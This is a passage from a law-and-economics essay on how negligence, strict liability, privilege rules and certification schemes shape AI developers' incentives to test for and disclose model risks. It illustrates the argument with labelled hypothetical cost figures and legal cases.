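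If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers become a little suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent company earns $4 million. Testing now raises its expected profit from $4 million to $7 million, so the $2 million test is worth buying. Customers learn about the safe products but not the dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the additional information about safe products is worth more than the hidden information about dangerous ones.

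The result is essentially the same when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because the model assumes that customers are fully compensated and therefore don't care about the risk. Full compensation is an unrealistic assumption for deaths. The model also leaves out bystanders.

Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing as well as disclosure. California's SB 53 falls short of that, because it lets developers decide how thoroughly to assess their models.

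### Two liability rules compared

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test its chatbot in very long conversations. **All of these numbers are invented:**

- The test costs $5 million.
- There is a 30 percent chance that the chatbot has a serious fault.
- If the developer doesn't fix the fault, it will cause $100 million in injuries.
- If the test finds the fault, the developer can fix it completely for $20 million.

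Testing has an expected cost of $5 million + (0.3 × $20 million) = $11 million. Not testing has an expected injury cost of 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million, so testing is better for society. Whether the developer tests depends on how much of that $30 million it expects to pay.

| Liability rule | Cost to developer if it tests | Cost if it doesn't | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for what it knew | $11 million | Nothing | Don't test |
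| Liable for what it should have known; plaintiffs can always prove what the test would have found | $11 million | $30 million | Test |
| Liable for what it should have known; plaintiffs can prove it one time in ten | $11 million | $3 million | Don't test |

Under the second rule, testing is cheaper only if plaintiffs have more than about a 37 percent chance of proving what the test would have found (11 ÷ 30). If the fix prevents only 80 percent of the injuries, and the remaining victims win by using the test report to show what the developer knew, the expected cost of testing rises to $17 million and the threshold rises to 57 percent.

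Plaintiffs' chances are good when competitors have run the same test on similar models and published the results, but poor when the danger is new or only one company has a model capable enough to pose it. Plaintiffs may also struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organizations that test models independently. Some of these former employees probably still own shares in the developers, and the organizations depend on developers to voluntarily give them access to models.

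### Why Ramakrishnan now favors regulation in advance

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Bad publicity already gives them a reason not to look. A record of careful testing can help a company defend itself, but it may also help prove that the company's model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for AI because the companies hold so much of the expertise and technology needed to understand the risks.

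Liability could even encourage developers to publish their models' weights, which is a riskier kind of release. When a criminal plans a cyberattack using a model on the developer's servers, the victims may be able to prove it from the logs. But if the developer has published the weights, the victims may never be able to show which model the criminal used.

Insolvency is a further problem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. One of Ramakrishnan's examples involves a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs:

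| Program | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to society | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $200 million | $5 million |

Upgrading from the basic to the advanced program costs $40 million and prevents $1 billion in expected damage. Under strict liability, the upgrade saves the developer only $25 million, so a selfish developer would choose the basic program. Under negligence, if the advanced program would persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, the upgrade would save it the whole $50 million in expected liability, which is more than the upgrade costs.

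Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program, but that program costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million. These figures do support the broader conclusion that no liability rule is enough for harms this large. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

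In a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to empower government officials or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that they do.

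### The case for relying on liability

The duty to test in *Borel* already penalizes some deliberate ignorance, and a company that suspected a danger and chose not to look for it could face punitive damages. But a plaintiff would first have to prove that the company suspected the danger. An engineer's rejected request for a test would be good evidence of this, whereas there would be little to show it if nobody at the company had raised the question.

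Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a plaintiff may have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and Weil argues that none may exist when a model behaves in ways that researchers cannot yet predict or prevent. If the developer skipped a test, the plaintiff must also prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would only have to prove that the model caused the injury. The developer in the chatbot example would then expect to pay the full $30 million if it didn't test, provided that victims could trace their injuries to the chatbot.

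Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining risk is too great, and that they often require less proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. He also suggests letting a jury infer negligence from an egregious malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a suicide. This would remove much of the benefit of not testing in such cases. He doubts that strict liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, because evidence of blame would still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering.

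*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes earlier economic models in which strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Wagner objects that one of those models, in Shavell (1992), wrongly assumes that victims have some other way to get the evidence they need. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also find that insurance can weaken the incentive to learn about a risk, since a company that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is can insure against the uncertainty instead. An insurer could counter this by requiring tests before selling a policy.

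To address insolvency, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe, so that a developer pays for part of that risk while it still has the money. But a jury would have to put a price on a disaster that had not happened, and a developer that expected such awards would have another reason not to write down its risk estimates.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of a nuclear operator's safety governance could lower its liability and help it get insurance. But nuclear operators must give regulators evidence of safety, so they cannot avoid looking for risks as easily as AI developers can.

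Lawsuits themselves also produce information. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) argues that courts have advantages over other institutions in producing it, including opposing sides with similar amounts at stake and distance from interest-group politics. The tobacco litigation produced information this way, although it took decades. Discovery can reveal only what a company recorded or its employees remember.

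### What companies have done under threat of suit

There is little direct evidence of how lawsuits affect AI testing. The lack of chemical research is consistent with Wagner's theory, but Wagner recognizes that weak regulation and the cost of testing could also explain much of it.

OpenAI published more about self-harm after the Raines sued it in August 2025, including an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a lawsuit makes a company say less about risks. The publications don't show whether OpenAI's lawyers discouraged other tests. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and a less prominent developer might have reacted differently.

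After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75 (Kachalia et al., 2010). Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the program may not account for the whole drop. Still, the study suggests that admitting mistakes need not lead to many more lawsuits, at least when the hospital also offers payment.

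### Protecting reports and internal reviews

One way to encourage people to disclose risks is to limit how their disclosures can be used against them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and an injured passenger can still sue the airline.

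The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is more relevant to lawsuits. It generally keeps out of court the analyses that hospitals prepare for specialized patient safety organizations, but leaves the original medical records available. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's report to a shared safety body but not the underlying conversations or test results. Victims would lose some candid explanations of what went wrong, but they would lose much more if a company could protect a test result simply by putting it in a report.

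Companies have also asked judges to recognize a self-critical analysis privilege, which would keep their internal safety reviews confidential even if no lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court protected a hospital's review of patient care because doctors might not criticize colleagues frankly if patients could use their words in court. Other courts have been skeptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to give an injured ship worker the minutes of safety committee meetings held before the accident, reasoning that companies already have strong reasons to conduct routine safety reviews, including the wish to avoid lawsuits.

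For AI, this privilege could prevent injured people from using a developer's red-team report as evidence. Such a report is a self-critical analysis, and it may be the only proof that the developer knew of the fault. Without the report, a family might lose its claim for punitive damages or be unable to show that the developer had a duty to warn.

### Trading liability for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

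Certification would reward developers for letting outsiders examine their practices, which could uncover dangers before anyone was injured. Third parties are the most likely to lose from this bargain. The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker, for example, could lose her tort claims if the company had been certified. The effect would also depend heavily on how misuse is defined, since OpenAI has described Adam Raine's own conversations about suicide as misuse. Certifiers might also compete for developers by setting easy standards, and Ball proposes safeguards against this.

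Kierans and colleagues cite as a model the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They note that the cap is meant to get compensation to victims quickly but does not limit the harm itself. If the damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on the government for further help. Ball's proposal, as outlined, includes no comparable fund for people hurt by misuse.

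### Penalizing ignorance or requiring tests

Extra damages for failing to investigate would preserve injured people's rights. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider these damages for developers that injure someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the risk, or did not hire competent independent evaluators. In the chatbot example, where plaintiffs succeed one time in ten, damages of about four times the actual loss would make testing cheaper than not testing. Extra damages would not help if plaintiffs could never prove their case, and they would do little to deter a company already facing bankruptcy.

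Courts could also order a company to pay for research into harm it may have caused. The legal scholar Alexandra Lahav calls this a "knowledge remedy", and *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on her idea. The research would help future plaintiffs more than the person already injured, who might wait years for the results.

Mandatory outside evaluation would do most to prevent the problem, because a developer could no longer avoid bad news by declining to test. Injured people would lose nothing if they could still sue and obtain the reports. Wagner (2004) warned that existing laws penalize companies for assessing their own harms, because doing so brings more regulation, so evaluators would need to look for dangers whether or not the developer had reported any. Regulators would also have to decide what to test, and their tests could miss dangers. Polinsky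 and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Similarly, a required chatbot test of 50 messages could miss a fault that appears after 500.
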